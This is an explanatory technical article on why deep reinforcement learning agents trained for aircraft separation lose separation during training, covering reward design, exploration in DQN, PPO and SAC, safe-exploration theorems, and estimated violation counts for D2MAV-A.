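# Safety during training of deep reinforcement learning agents for aircraft separation: why violations occur before policies converge

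## Aircraft separation and how a reinforcement learning agent learns it

Aircraft separation means keeping every aircraft at least a set distance from every other. Air traffic controllers do most of this work, using radar and radio. Since the late 2010s, researchers have also trained software to do it using deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error from a numerical reward. An agent trained this way has to try bad decisions to learn that they are bad, and a bad decision can put two aircraft too close together. In simulation, this happens many times before the agent's behaviour settles.

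Safety during training is separate from the safety of the finished agent. The finished agent may also be safe only while a protective component stays switched on. Distinguishing these cases requires terms from air traffic control and machine learning.

### Separation minima, conflicts and near misses

A separation minimum is the smallest horizontal or vertical distance that the rules allow between two aircraft in a given airspace. It depends largely on how well the controller can see the traffic. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the minimums in the United States, and its *Section 5. Radar Separation* gives 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) as the normal figure for en route traffic below roughly 60,000 feet, and 10 above that. The usual figure near airports is 3 nautical miles, rising to 5 where a single radar antenna is 40 miles or more away. Two aircraft lined up for the same runway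 may be as close as 2.5 nautical miles if several conditions hold. Some en route airspace up to about 23,000 feet also has a 3-mile minimum, subject to conditions on radar range and data quality. The common vertical minimum is 1,000 feet, according to the magazine FLYING. Aircraft need only horizontal or vertical separation, not both, so two that cross at the same point on the map are legally separated if one flies 1,000 feet above the other.

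Small drones have no settled separation distance. *Safe separation defined*, an article from the American pilots' association AOPA, gives an early working definition of "well clear" as 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically between a small drone and a crewed aircraft. ASTM International's *Standard Specification for Detect and Avoid System Performance Requirements* (2025) also covers encounters between small drones and crewed aircraft. The trade news site Unmanned Airspace reported in an undated article that U-space, the European traffic system for drones, still lacked a standard distance. Ryan (2026) reported in *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* that Part 108, the American rule for drone flights beyond the operator's sight, was still under federal review on 3 December 2026. Researchers studying drone separation therefore have to choose their own threshold, and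 two studies that both count losses of separation may define them differently.

A conflict is a predicted loss of separation: the two aircraft will come closer than the minimum if nobody acts. The simplest way to detect one is to extend each aircraft's present speed and heading in a straight line. If $p$ is the position of one aircraft relative to the other and $v$ its relative velocity, the closest approach comes at time

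$$t^* = -\frac{p \cdot v}{\lVert v \rVert^2}, \qquad \text{at distance } \lVert p + t^* v \rVert .$$

Two aircraft are in conflict if they are predicted to come closer than the minimum separation within a chosen look-ahead time. For example, two aircraft flying straight at each other with a combined speed of 600 knots close 10 nautical miles a minute. If they start 20 miles apart and the minimum is 5 miles, the conflict becomes a loss of separation after a minute and a half.

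A loss of separation (LOS) is a breach of the separation minimum. It is usually far from a collision, so safety studies also count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which aircraft come much closer. The FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* defines an NMAC as an incident in which a collision was possible because two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other, or in which a pilot or crew member reported a collision hazard. A simulator has no crew to file a report, so simulation studies need a purely geometric definition. EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, defines an NMAC as less than 500 feet of horizontal separation and less than 100 feet of vertical separation. *On-Board equipment dependent Near Midair Collision volume definition for cooperative UAVs* (2022) quotes this definition and questions whether terms made for crewed aircraft should apply to drones unrevised. Because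 500 feet is only about a thirty-sixth of a 3-nautical-mile minimum, an agent can lose separation often and still produce very few NMACs.

### Layers of protection

Air traffic management uses several layers of defence against collisions. *Simulation Framework for Tactical Separation Assurance Service using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yarramreddy, de Alvear Cárdenas and colleagues, 2025), a NASA report, describes the layers planned for drones. Strategic deconfliction shifts departure times before take-off so that fewer conflicts arise. Tactical separation assurance starts about three minutes before a predicted near mid-air collision (NMAC) and changes an aircraft's speed, altitude or heading. A detect-and-avoid function handles encounters that were noticed only at the last minute or that earlier manoeuvres failed to resolve. Onboard collision avoidance is the last resort. On crewed aircraft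 this is the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which applies fixed rules and resolves encounters with vertical manoeuvres, or its successor ACAS X, which uses a probabilistic model of where the aircraft will go.

The agents discussed here mostly work in the tactical layer, where they have minutes rather than seconds to keep aircraft apart by the full separation minimum. Another system is responsible for preventing collisions at the last moment.

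### A simulated sector as a learning problem

In 2020, Brittain, Yang and Wei built D2MAV-A, a system often used as an example. It operates in a simulated sector of airspace where aircraft follow fixed routes that cross or merge. There is no central controller. Each aircraft is an agent that chooses every 12 seconds to slow down, hold its speed or speed up.

Researchers describe such a task as a Markov decision process. *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning in Aviation Applications* (Razzaghi, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022) lists the parts of this process as states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to the next, rewards and a discount factor. The learning methods common in this field are model-free, so the agent does not receive the transition probabilities and has to learn from the results of its actions.

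The *state* is the information the agent uses to make decisions. In the predecessor of D2MAV-A, described in *Autonomous Air Traffic Controller*, Brittain and Wei (2019) gave each aircraft its own speed, acceleration, route, distance to the next intersection and distance to its exit, plus the same data for the three closest relevant aircraft. They left out traffic that had already passed the intersection and found this filtering critical for the agents to learn at all. D2MAV-A instead uses an attention network, which weighs data from any number of surrounding aircraft and condenses it into a vector of constant length.

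The *action* is one of the three speed choices. After it, the simulator moves all traffic forward by 12 seconds and returns a new state and a *reward*, a number that scores the step. With $d_t$ as the distance in nautical miles to the nearest aircraft, the reward has this form:

$$
r_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } d_t < 3 \\ -\alpha + \beta d_t & \text{if } 3 \le d_t < 10 \\ 0 & \text{if } d_t \ge 10 \end{cases} \;\; - \;\; \begin{cases} \psi & \text{if the agent changes speed} \\ 0 & \text{if it holds} \end{cases}
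$$

The distance part has the same form as in the 2019 predecessor, where Brittain and Wei set $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 0.005$. These values give a graded penalty of 0.05 at 10 miles, which grows to 0.085 just outside 3 miles and then jumps to 1. A later paper from the same line of work, *Improving Autonomous Separation Assurance through Distributed Reinforcement Learning with Attention Networks* (Brittain, Alvarez and Breeden, 2023), gives a sense of the scale of $\psi$, with penalties of 0.001 for a speed change and 0.01 for an altitude change. Brittain and Wei use "conflict" for the loss of separation itself, a distance below 3 nautical miles. They describe the sector as en route, although 3 miles is the usual American minimum near airports and applies en route only in special areas.

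The middle line of the formula is a penalty only as long as $\beta d_t$ stays below $\alpha$. Raising the slope $\beta$ from 0.005 to 0.05 would turn it into a bonus of 0.05 at 3 miles and 0.4 just inside 10, so an agent would earn more with a neighbour 9 miles away than with no other aircraft around. The choice of units can have the same effect. Brittain and colleagues give a slope of 0.0001 and an outer limit of 3,280 feet, which is 1,000 metres. The penalty fades to zero exactly at that limit if distances are in metres, but it would become a bonus beyond 1,000 feet if they were in feet.

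The agent does not try to make each single reward as large as possible. It maximises the *return*, the sum of all future rewards, in which the *discount factor* $\gamma$ shrinks the later ones:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Brittain and Wei used $\gamma = 0.99$. At 12 seconds a step, a penalty five minutes away still counts for 78 per cent of its value. Suppose an aircraft holds its speed while its nearest neighbour is 5.5, 4.5, 3.5 and then 2.5 miles away at successive steps. The return over the four steps is about −1.20, and most of it comes from the last step. If slowing down at the first step, for a penalty of 0.001, had kept the gap at 5 miles from then on, the return would have been about −0.29. The agent has to learn this difference, and it can do so only by experiencing both outcomes or similar ones.

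This formula penalises a loss of separation but does not forbid it. Before discounting, about thirteen steps of legal flight at a distance of 5 miles incur the same total penalty as one step inside the 3-mile limit. A more recent paper, *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* (2026), divides the penalty more finely. It penalises an expected conflict according to the time left, a loss of separation according to how near it is to an NMAC, and the NMAC itself with a large extra sum.

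The *policy* is the rule that maps states to actions. In D2MAV-A, the policy is one neural network, and every aircraft applies its own copy to its surroundings. Training pools the experience of all the aircraft. An *episode* is one simulated run from start to end. In the 2019 system, 30 aircraft entered the sector at random times over four to six minutes, and the episode ended when the last one left.

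### How DQN, PPO and SAC choose actions while learning

An agent has to explore by trying actions other than the one it currently estimates to be best, because otherwise it would never learn what those actions lead to. Three algorithms account for much of the work on separation, and each explores differently.

A deep Q-network (DQN) learns a value $Q(s,a)$ for every available action, which is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting well afterwards. After each step it moves the old estimate towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best next action. To explore, the agent picks any action at random with probability $\epsilon$, and otherwise it picks the one with the highest value. Yarramreddy and colleagues trained a variant, Double DQN, in which one network selects the next action and a second evaluates it, because a single network doing both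 tends to overestimate the value of the action it selects. They started with $\epsilon = 1$, so that the first actions were random, and lowered it to 0.25 over 500,000 time steps. Their drone could choose among 91 headings, from 45 degrees left to 45 degrees right. If the agent in the D2MAV-A sector used the same final setting, it would take its highest-valued speed choice 83 per cent of the time and each of the other two about 8 per cent. The random draw ignores the traffic, so it is as likely to select speeding up 3.1 miles behind another aircraft as 30 miles behind it.

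Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method behind D2MAV-A, has no separate random draw. The network's output is itself a set of probabilities, for instance 0.3 for slowing down, 0.5 for holding and 0.2 for speeding up, and the agent samples from them. Actions that did better than expected become more probable. An extra term in the training objective rewards entropy, a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread, and so discourages the network from settling on one action too early. What gives PPO its name is a limit on the size of each update. With $\rho$ as the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and $A$ as the amount by which the outcome beat expectation, PPO maximises

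$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 0.8,\, 1.2)\, A\big)\big],$$

where 0.8 and 1.2 follow from Brittain and Wei's setting of 0.2. If slowing down had a probability of 0.30 and turned out well, the objective offers no further gain for raising it past 0.36 in that update. The limit keeps learning stable. It puts no bound on how dangerous a sampled action may be.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) also samples from probabilities, but it makes randomness part of the goal. The agent maximises

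$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t \big(r_t + \tau\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(\cdot \mid s_t))\big)\Big],$$

in which $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy $\pi$ in state $s_t$ and the temperature $\tau$ sets its weight. For three equally likely actions the entropy is about 1.1, and for a certain choice it is zero. At a temperature of 0.01, to take an illustrative value, acting at random would earn a bonus of 0.011 a step. That outweighs the fee for a speed change and is tiny beside the penalty for losing separation. SAC therefore tends to stay random where the choice makes little difference and to become decisive where it matters, provided that the network has already learnt which states are dangerous. Brittain and colleagues found SAC very sensitive to the temperature, and they needed a schedule that adjusts the target level of entropy during training to get good results.

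DQN, SAC and PPO also differ in how they use experience. DQN and SAC are off-policy, meaning they store past steps in a memory and learn from them repeatedly, even though an older version of the policy produced them. Brittain and colleagues used a memory of eight million steps. PPO is on-policy, so it learns from steps the current policy has just generated, then needs new ones. In *BlueSky-Gym*, Groot, Leto and colleagues (2024) trained PPO, SAC and two other off-policy methods for two million steps each on a set of air traffic tasks. No method was best on every task, but PPO often trailed, which they attributed to its less efficient use of samples. They still recommend PPO where samples are easy to generate, because each update takes less computation. That recommendation makes sense in a simulator, but the trade-off would be different if every sample were a real flight.

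Developers usually switch exploration off after training. The agent then takes the action with the highest value or probability, so it can behave much more cautiously in a final test than it ever did while learning.

### Why the learning happens in simulators

An air traffic simulator moves each aircraft according to a model of its performance, much faster than real time, and passes the positions and speeds to the learning program. D2MAV-A learned in BlueSky, an open-source simulator from Delft University of Technology that handles both airliners and drones. Groot and colleagues built BlueSky-Gym, a library on top of BlueSky that provides seven standard tasks, including merging into a stream of arrivals and crossing a crowded sector. Every run starts from randomly generated conditions so that the agent cannot memorise a sequence of moves. Only one aircraft learns in these tasks and the rest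 follow set rules, so they are simpler than the D2MAV-A sector, where all the aircraft learn at once.

NASA's counterpart for low-altitude flight is Fe3, short for Flexible engine for Fast-time evaluation of Flight environments. It models the flight dynamics and energy use of small drones and runs many scenarios in parallel on graphics processors. In the set-up used by Yarramreddy and colleagues, two drones start 4,000 metres from the point where their paths cross and fly at 20 metres per second, so they would reach it in 200 seconds. Fe3 detects the conflict and calculates the state and the reward. The agent, which runs in a separate program, returns a new heading. This repeats until the conflict is over or the drones collide.

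Brittain and colleagues give two reasons for training agents in a simulator. It lets researchers explore situations too dangerous to fly, and the dense urban air traffic for which they want to train agents does not exist yet, so there are no operational records to learn from. A third reason is that a simulator can run many flights quickly. For their sector with two intersections, Brittain and Wei ran 20,000 episodes of 30 aircraft, or 600,000 simulated flights, in less than four days.

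## Why a learning agent loses separation

An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes, and mistakes in air traffic are harder to learn from than those in many other tasks. Their effects may take minutes to appear, losses of separation are rare, and neighbouring aircraft may be learning too.

### An untrained network acts almost at random

Before training, a neural network's weights are random, so its outputs bear no useful relation to the traffic. A PPO network with three speed choices typically starts by giving each a probability of about a third. A DQN starts with arbitrary values for its actions, and its exploration schedule makes it pick actions at random instead of using those values. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) notes that most reinforcement learning algorithms begin with no knowledge of the task and learn about it by exploring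 at random.

In a sector with crossing routes, aircraft that change speed at random reach the intersection in an unplanned order and at unplanned spacing. Whether they stay 3 miles apart then depends on chance and traffic density. This early phase ends fairly soon because the first lessons are the easiest, but designers deliberately have the agent keep taking random actions long afterward.

### Exploration continues by design

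The NASA study by Yarramreddy and colleagues shows how much randomness a training run can contain. They generated 150 conflicts between two drones at the same altitude, with headings that differed by 20 to 160 degrees, and ran the set for 50 epochs (complete passes), for a total of 7,500 runs. Only one of the two drones manoeuvred. Its network received ten numbers, including the relative position and velocity and the time to conflict, and returned a value for each of the 91 possible headings. After each epoch, they tested the network on the same 100 additional conflicts.

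The agent resolved a very high share of conflicts even in the early epochs, and that share rose during training. The smallest distance between the drones during a conflict also grew, and the agent resolved conflicts well before the one-minute limit at which another system should take over. In the first conflict of epoch 50, the drone turned 35 degrees left, then 57 degrees right, then 22 degrees left towards its destination. The training curves were still oscillating at that point, and Yarramreddy and colleagues concluded that the policy had not converged. They had built the experiment to test the simulation framework and had not tuned the reward or the network.

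Exploration in this study never stops, because the probability of a random heading falls to 0.25 and stays there. (The decline takes 500,000 steps, so the 7,500 runs would reach that floor only if they averaged at least 67 steps each.) At the floor, the probability that ten successive decisions are all non-random is

$$0.75^{10} \approx 0.056,$$

or about 6 per cent. The other 94 per cent of such sequences contain at least one random heading, and the average is two and a half.

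Random actions are not always unsafe. The headings in this study lie within 45 degrees of the original route, so a drone that chose a new heading at random at every step would still roughly follow its route, but would make only 90 per cent of its normal progress. Starting 4,000 metres from the crossing, it would arrive about 23 seconds late, when the other drone was already some 450 metres past. Yarramreddy and colleagues attribute the high early success to a crude policy that the agent learned quickly and later refined, but this geometry suggests that chance may also have helped. Random turns also carried no risk of conflict with a third drone, because only two were in the air.

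The danger of a random action depends on how much time is left to correct it. With several minutes left, the agent can undo a bad heading at the next decision, but with ten seconds left it may not be able to. Random selection ignores this difference. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) points out that other common exploration rules, even those that treat untried actions optimistically, also do nothing to avoid dangerous situations.

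### Consequences arrive minutes later

Suppose an agent slows one aircraft by 10 knots so that another can cross ahead of it. The manoeuvre takes six minutes to open a gap of one nautical mile. D2MAV-A makes a decision every 12 seconds, or thirty in that time. If a quarter of them are random, seven or eight do not reflect what the agent has learned. When separation is then lost, the agent receives a penalty that does not identify which of the thirty decisions caused the loss. Machine learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

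When two aircraft fly at the same speed on routes that cross at a right angle, and one is a distance $d$ behind the other, their closest approach is $d/\sqrt{2}$. To stay 3 miles apart, the second aircraft has to be 4.2 miles behind. If both would otherwise reach the crossing together, a speed difference of 10 knots takes about 25 minutes to produce that gap. So if the agent could create only a 10-knot difference, two aircraft due at the crossing together in 20 minutes would be certain to lose separation, even though they might still be 100 miles apart and the agent would be receiving no penalty.

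Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020) call this "delayed danger" in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*. Their example is a tightrope walker who has lost balance but not yet fallen. Every available action leads to a fall, but the reward at that moment is zero, so an agent that judged each situation only by its immediate reward would not detect the danger.

In DQN, information about a loss of separation reaches earlier decisions slowly. The first update after the loss lowers only the value of the last action before it. A later update can then use that lower value to adjust the value of the previous action, and so on backwards. In a simple table of values, the information would need at least thirty updates, in the right order, to reach a decision thirty steps earlier. A neural network can shorten this process because it generalises between similar states. In the Fe3 study, however,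 the second network, which evaluates the next action, slows learning because it moves only 1 per cent of the way towards the main network at each time step, and so needs 69 steps to close half the difference. Yarramreddy and colleagues accept this slower learning in exchange for stability. Until the information reaches the early decision, nothing in the agent's value estimates discourages it from repeating the mistake.

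D2MAV-A's graded penalty starts when another aircraft comes within 10 miles, so the agent gets feedback before it loses separation. This shortens the delay between a bad decision and its penalty but does not eliminate it, because the agent may have made the decision when the aircraft were much farther apart.

### The agent has few examples of what it must avoid

A penalty has no effect on the policy until the agent has incurred it. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* notes that an agent exploring at random must visit an undesirable state before it can label the state undesirable. One visit is seldom enough. If an action leads to a loss of separation one time in fifty, the agent needs fifty attempts on average to see the first loss.

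Until then the network's estimates are guesses, and choosing the action with the highest estimate turns their errors into violations. Suppose that all 91 headings in the Fe3 study were equally good, and that the network's estimates had independent, normally distributed errors with the same standard deviation. The highest estimate would then be about 2.5 standard deviations above the true value on average. The agent therefore tends to pick an action that it overrates. A bad outcome then corrects the estimate, but when the action is dangerous, that outcome is a violation. If the agent underrates an action, it avoids that action except when exploring, so the error can last.

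The reward also has to account for the collision itself. In the Fe3 study, the reward at the end of a run is 0.75, minus 0.5 if less than a minute remained before the predicted collision, minus a penalty for extra energy. The published formula has no separate term for a collision, so a run that ends in a collision and a run that the agent resolves with 59 seconds to spare both receive 0.25 before the energy penalty. The agent therefore can't learn from this reward that a collision is worse than a late resolution.

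Groot, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra (2024), in *Analysis of the impact of traffic density on training of reinforcement learning*, tested whether an agent learns better when losses of separation, which they call "intrusions", are more frequent. In ordinary traffic, most steps contain no intrusion or near-intrusion, so most of the data carry no information about how to avoid one. They therefore trained the agent in denser traffic.

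They simulated small drones in an urban airspace with 16 layers, each 50 feet deep, over a disc 3 kilometres in radius. Drones that stayed in their layer flew straight and never gave way. Drones that were changing layers had to avoid them, with a minimum of 50 metres horizontally or one layer vertically. The agents learned with SAC and controlled speed, heading and rate of climb. At each time step they received a penalty of 0.25 for every intrusion in progress, and otherwise nothing. Groot and colleagues compared them with a geometric rule that makes the smallest change of velocity needed to resolve a conflict. In the first experiment, each agent met the same density in training and in testing:

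| Drones per square nautical mile | Losses per 1,000 layer changes, geometric rule | Losses per 1,000 layer changes, trained agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.6 | 5.0 | +88% |
| 50 | 2.8 | 5.2 | +86% |
| 100 | 7.7 | 6.4 | −17% |
| 150 | 12.3 | 12.0 | −3% |
| 200 | 18.2 | 20.4 | +12% |
| 300 | 35.0 | 24.5 | −30% |

The agent did much worse than the rule in light traffic and better in the densest traffic, though it did not gain on the rule steadily as density rose. This is partly because the rule works less well in crowded airspace, where the smallest change that avoids one drone may lead towards another.

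In the second experiment, Groot and colleagues separated the effects of training from those of testing by training agents at densities of 25, 300 and 2,000 and testing each across the whole range. The agent trained at 25 did badly in dense traffic because it had learned to slow its climb or descent and wait for a gap, which works only while the layers are fairly empty. The agent trained at 2,000 had fewer losses of separation than the geometric rule at nearly every density, and it also did better than agents trained at the test density. At the lowest densities it was only about equal to the rule, and its losses there were more severe than in denser traffic.

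Groot and colleagues attribute the improvement to dense traffic producing more losses and near-losses to learn from, and more varied ones. They base the second reason on a comparison of agents trained at 300 and at 2,000, which performed alike up to a density of 150 but differently above it. This suggests that the denser training taught more about conflicts with several drones at once.

This result means that safe training conflicts directly with a good final policy. The agents trained in denser traffic earned lower returns while learning, as expected given their more frequent losses of separation, but were safer after training. At a density of 2,000, the simulated area would hold about 16,500 drones, and training in such traffic is possible only where losses of separation cause no harm.

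### The neighbours are learning too

In those experiments, about one drone in twenty changed layers while the rest flew straight, and Groot and colleagues limit their conclusions to a single learning agent. In D2MAV-A, by contrast, the aircraft share one network, so each update changes the behaviour of all of them at once.

The result of an aircraft's action depends on what its neighbours do next. Early in training, a neighbour may hold its speed most of the time, so slowing down reliably opens a gap. Once the network learns to slow down, both aircraft do so and still arrive at the crossing together, only later. Slowing down no longer prevents a loss of separation, although neither the sector nor the rules have changed. The agents have to learn a convention that distinguishes between them, for example that the aircraft further from the intersection gives way, and every step towards it changes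 the problem again. This is called non-stationarity, meaning that the probabilities the agent is trying to learn keep changing while it learns them.

Stored experience makes the problem worse for DQN and SAC, because older entries in their replay buffers record how neighbouring aircraft behaved under policies they no longer follow. PPO avoids most of this because it learns only from recently collected steps.

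The neighbours also explore. If four nearby aircraft each act at random a quarter of the time, all four follow their learned policy at only 32 per cent of steps ($0.75^4$). A manoeuvre that would have been safe can then fail because another aircraft took a random action, and the agent may wrongly learn that the manoeuvre is unsafe. An experimenter could measure how many losses of separation this causes by training the same agent twice, once among neighbours with a fixed policy and once among neighbours that learn, and comparing the counts.

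### Why an agent without prior knowledge cannot avoid every violation

Better algorithms can reduce each of these causes. A more general argument sets a limit to how far they can go.

Two simulated sectors can be identical except for what happens when an aircraft 4 miles behind another speeds up before a merge. In the first sector it fits into the stream, and in the second it loses separation. An agent that never speeds up receives the same observations and rewards in both sectors, so it cannot tell which one it is in. Never speeding up is needlessly cautious in the first sector, but trying it causes a violation in the second. A learning algorithm can avoid this choice only with information from another source, because the agent's own experience cannot distinguish the sectors until it speeds up.

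The survey *Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also concludes that some violations during training are inevitable without full knowledge of the environment or perfect prior knowledge. Roderick and colleagues note that if the agent starts with no information, nobody can guarantee anything about even its first action.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a strong version of the argument for agents that must eventually act as well as possible, from wherever they find themselves, in every environment a computer could simulate. If such an agent tried some course of action only a limited number of times, one could construct an environment that matches the real one up to the last attempt but gives the highest possible reward for ever after one more. The agent would behave identically in both environments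 and miss that reward, which contradicts the requirement. It must therefore keep trying every course of action. As a result, with probability 1, any event within the agent's reach either happens or the agent loses the ability to bring it about. The proof assumes that no course of action in the real environment earns close to the maximum reward for ever.

The event could be the destruction of the agent, as in the title, or a loss of separation. The theorem applies to an endless run without restarts and to a standard of performance that no air traffic agent has to meet. That standard is incompatible with lasting safety, so a designer who wants safety has to give up some optimality or provide the agent with some knowledge.

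An agent can also decide to stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing now but might start giving 1 forever at some unknown step. After a failed attempt at step 100, the expected value of trying again is at most about 0.46, so an agent that compares expected values chooses the 0.5. It is safe from then on, but it never finds out whether the better reward existed.

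The agents described so far lose separation partly because they start without knowledge that is already available. For example, the formula for closest approach predicts that two aircraft flying straight at each other will meet, so an agent does not need to learn this by trial. Later sections describe ways to supply such knowledge, including shields and existing conflict-resolution rules.

### What theorems on safe exploration assume and prove

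Several groups have proved that an agent can explore with few or no violations. Their results are compatible with the general argument because each proof assumes some prior knowledge, uses a different definition of a violation, or allows a limited number of violations.

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to return home. They assume that the agent starts with a belief $\beta$, a probability distribution over the ways in which the environment might work. An exploring policy $\pi_o$ is safe at level $\delta$ if some return policy $\pi_r$ exists such that

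$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_o}\big[\Pr(\text{return to the start from } S_T \text{ using } \pi_r)\big] \ge \delta,$$

where $S_T$ is the state the agent has reached when someone recalls it at a random time $T$. They prove that deciding whether such a policy exists is NP-hard in general, which means that nobody knows a method that solves every case in a time polynomial in its size. They then derive a stricter condition that a computer can check efficiently. Any policy that meets it is safe at level $\delta$, but it may explore less than the best safe policy would.

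In a simulation on 2 square kilometres of Martian terrain, a rover constrained to a safety level of 0.98 learned more about the terrain than an unconstrained one, which soon got stuck in a crater. However, the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the initial belief, and the ability to return home is a poor definition of safety for air traffic. Two aircraft that pass a mile apart can both still return, but they have lost separation. Moldovan and Abbeel mention that their framework also accepts a limit on the probability of leaving a predefined safe set, which would fit air traffic better.

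*Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) studies constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximises a reward while keeping a separate safety cost under a limit. The paper assumes finite sets of states and actions, episodes of fixed length, and unknown transition probabilities, rewards and costs. With earlier algorithms for this problem, the total violation could grow with the square root of the number of episodes, so a run four times as long could have twice the violation.

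Their first result assumes that the agent already has a policy whose expected cost $c^0$ is strictly below the limit $\tau$. The algorithm runs this policy until it has enough data. After that it considers only policies that stay under the limit even on a pessimistic estimate of their cost, and picks the one with the best optimistic estimate of reward. With $V_c(\pi_k)$ as the expected cost of the policy in episode $k$, Liu and colleagues prove that

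$$\Pr\big(V_c(\pi_k) \le \tau \text{ in every episode } k\big) \ge 1 - q$$

for any small $q$ that the designer chooses.

Training with "zero violation" can still include losses of separation, because the limit applies to the expected cost and has to be above zero. If the cost were the number of losses and the limit $\tau$ were 0.1 per episode, 20,000 episodes could contain 2,000 losses on average without exceeding the limit.

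The second result does not require a known safe policy. The agent needs to know only that one exists and what its constraint value is. The total excess over the limit then stays below a constant, however long training lasts, but Liu and colleagues say that the algorithm violates the constraint in the first episodes. The total also lets safe episodes offset unsafe ones, although a safe episode does not undo a loss of separation in another.

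Both results are far from the scale of a real separation task. The bound on the reward that the algorithms may give up while learning grows with the number of states to the power of 1.5. Dividing each of the ten numbers in the Fe3 study into ten ranges would give $10^{10}$ states, and this factor alone would be $10^{15}$.

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, accept that violations are unavoidable for an agent without a model and ask how many it needs. After each step, the agent receives a signal for damage or no damage. It rules out an action in a given state once that action has caused damage, or has led to a state in which it has already ruled out every action. Castellano and colleagues count an action as unsafe if it leaves any chance of later damage that no policy could remove. If the algorithm tries the remaining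 combinations of state and action uniformly at random, the expected number of unsafe trials is at most

$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{\rho}\,\log(|S||A|+1).$$

Here $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\rho$ is a lower bound on the nonzero transition probabilities. $L$ is the lag, the longest time that can pass before an unsafe action is revealed. Delayed consequences increase the bound through the factor $L+1$. If a bad speed choice takes thirty steps to show, this factor multiplies the bound by 31.

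The result assumes a finite number of states and the ability to try any action in any state on demand. A simulator may allow that, but real traffic does not. The bound can also be large. Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a square room with an obstacle, with 28,224 combinations of state and action, which makes the bound about 290,000 times $(L+1)/\rho$. The robot learned which actions to rule out over two million episodes, each of which ended with a collision or after 100 steps. After this training, it used that knowledge to reach a goal in all 100 test runs, while an ordinary Q-learning agent succeeded in 49 after as many as 50,000 episodes.

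The strict definition of an unsafe action raises another difficulty for air traffic. If wind or a pilot's error could cause a loss of separation after any action, every action would be unsafe and the agent would rule them all out. Castellano and colleagues also consider a relaxed version that permits a fixed number of damaging events in each run.

Roderick and colleagues come closest to safety throughout training. They guarantee that, with high probability, the agent never takes a dangerous action during training and takes only a limited number of steps that are clearly worse than the best safe policy. They point out that a high probability of safety at each step is a much weaker guarantee. If each step is safe with a probability of 0.999, independently of the others, the chance of completing 1,000 steps without a violation is 37 per cent.

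The stronger guarantee from Roderick and colleagues requires stronger assumptions. The states must be finite, the immediately dangerous actions must be known to the agent in advance, and the agent must start with a set of states and actions within which it can move freely and safely. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also starts from a known safe set, but covers only environments in which actions have fixed results. Roderick and colleagues allow random results and instead give the agent a measure of similarity between situations. This lets it apply what it learns in one situation to another, as a tightrope walker can practise on a rope a few feet from the ground because the body moves the same way on a high one.

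An aircraft responds to a command to slow by 10 knots in the same way whether its neighbour is 4 miles away or 40, so an agent could learn the response where there is plenty of room and apply it at closer range. The analogy would fail if the neighbour reacted differently at the two distances, as an aircraft with its own separation policy should.

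## How many violations training costs, and what convergence shows

Papers on aircraft separation seldom report how often their agents lost separation while learning. Most plot reward against training episodes and then report tests of the finished policy. The published results for D2MAV-A allow a rough estimate of the total number of losses during training. They also show how low the standard is for calling a training run converged.

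### D2MAV-A before and after training

In *A Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Approach to Autonomous Separation Assurance*, Brittain, Yang and Wei (2020) trained D2MAV-A in three simulated en route sectors with different layouts of crossing routes. Each episode had 30 Airbus A320s. The score, out of 30, was the number of aircraft that left the sector without coming within 3 nautical miles of another. The baseline policy chose each of the three speed actions with equal probability.

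They defined convergence as the first time the average score over 150 episodes reached the optimum. After 100,000 episodes of training, they tested the policy on 200 new episodes in each sector.

| Sector | Aircraft without a loss, random policy | Aircraft with a loss, random policy | Episodes to convergence | Aircraft without a loss, trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.77 | 12.23 | 3,994 | 29.99 |
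| B | 10.36 | 19.64 | 17,390 | 30 |
| C | 17.45 | 12.55 | 68,912 | 30 |

Four comparison methods trained for the same 100,000 episodes. All four converged in sector A, two in sector B and none in sector C. The random policy did almost as well in sector C as in sector A, yet D2MAV-A took 17 times as long to converge in sector C. So random speeds can work fairly well in a sector that still contains conflicts agents take a long time to learn to resolve.

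### An estimate of the violations during training

Brittain, Yang and Wei do not report a total for training, but their figures allow some arithmetic. Suppose that the untrained network loses separation as often as the random policy. In sector B, 19.64 aircraft per episode would then lose separation at the start. If this rate had persisted until convergence, the total would have been

$$19.64 \times 17{,}390 \approx 340{,}000 \text{ aircraft}.$$

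If the rate had instead fallen linearly to zero, the total would have been half that, about 170,000. The same assumption gives 24,000 aircraft in sector A and 430,000 in sector C.

The true figures are probably lower. Brittain, Yang and Wei describe learning curves on which D2MAV-A quickly reaches a good policy in all three sectors. The loss rate must therefore have dropped steeply at first, with most of the episodes before convergence removing only the last few losses. For example, if the rate in sector B had halved every 1,000 episodes, the total there would have been about 28,000.

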